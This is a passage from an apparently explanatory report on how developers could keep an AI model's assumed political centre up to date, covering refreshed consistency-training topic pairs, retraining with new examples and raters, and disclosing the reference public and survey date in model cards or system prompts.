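The midpoint used in consistency training stays fixed until someone writes new left-wing and right-wing texts, so the training doesn't make a model follow public opinion. The topic pairs also become dated. One pairs MSNBC with Fox News, although MSNBC became MS NOW in November 2025. Developers could write new pairs for each country and year, which would be fairly cheap because the method needs no human ratings. The researchers also suggest replacing the midpoint with the views of a representative citizens' assembly, possibly with models playing the citizens. Using models would bring back the problem that simulated people agree with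 one another more than real people do.

### New examples and new raters

The most thorough remedy is to redo post-training, the stage where developers can most directly set a model's stance. They would replace example answers that describe old disputes, update the written rules, and recruit new raters from the reference public. This remedy is also the most expensive, especially if the developer wants raters from many countries.

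Adding new examples to the old ones may not be enough to correct the centre. Suppose the old answers average 0, the new ones average +0.20 to match the current public, and a fifth of the examples are new. If the model's position follows the average, it moves only to +0.04. The developer would have to remove the old political examples or give the new ones much more weight.

New raters can introduce their own slant if they don't resemble the public. Counting approval separately on each side, as Stray's maximum equal approval does, would prevent the larger group of raters from setting the centre. Bhatia and colleagues' experiments suggest that raters also need to compare answers that differ politically. If all the answers take the same stance, a company could replace every rater without changing the model's politics.

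Retraining can also change behaviour that has nothing to do with politics, so the developer has to repeat its other tests before release. The new centre starts to go out of date as soon as training ends. A typical model stays in use for more than a year, so a developer would need to combine new ratings with a faster remedy, such as search, to cover events between retrainings.

### Stating the public and the date

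A developer can tell users which centre a model assumes, even if it can't correct that centre. In the model card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and tests, it could state, for example, that it checked the model's political balance against a survey of Canadian adults in October 2026 and has not checked it for other countries. A chatbot could add a shorter version to answers on topics where countries differ greatly or opinion has recently moved.

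Anthropic already discloses part of this. As Willison (2026) notes, it publishes the current and past system prompts for its consumer apps, though not for Claude Code or Claude Cowork, its products for programming and office work. Anyone can therefore see when the instructions on balance changed. The published Fable 5.1 prompt also gives the model's knowledge cutoff, but that isn't a reference date for public opinion. Readers also still can't tell whose disputes the developer had in mind.

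Many users may ignore such a statement. In 1,534 comparisons between pairs of search-based answers, Yang found no significant link between people's preferences and the political leaning of the cited news sources. The statement would be more useful to organisations that choose a model for others, such as a Norwegian school or a Canadian ministry. They could compare the public named in the statement with their own and run a local test before adopting the model.
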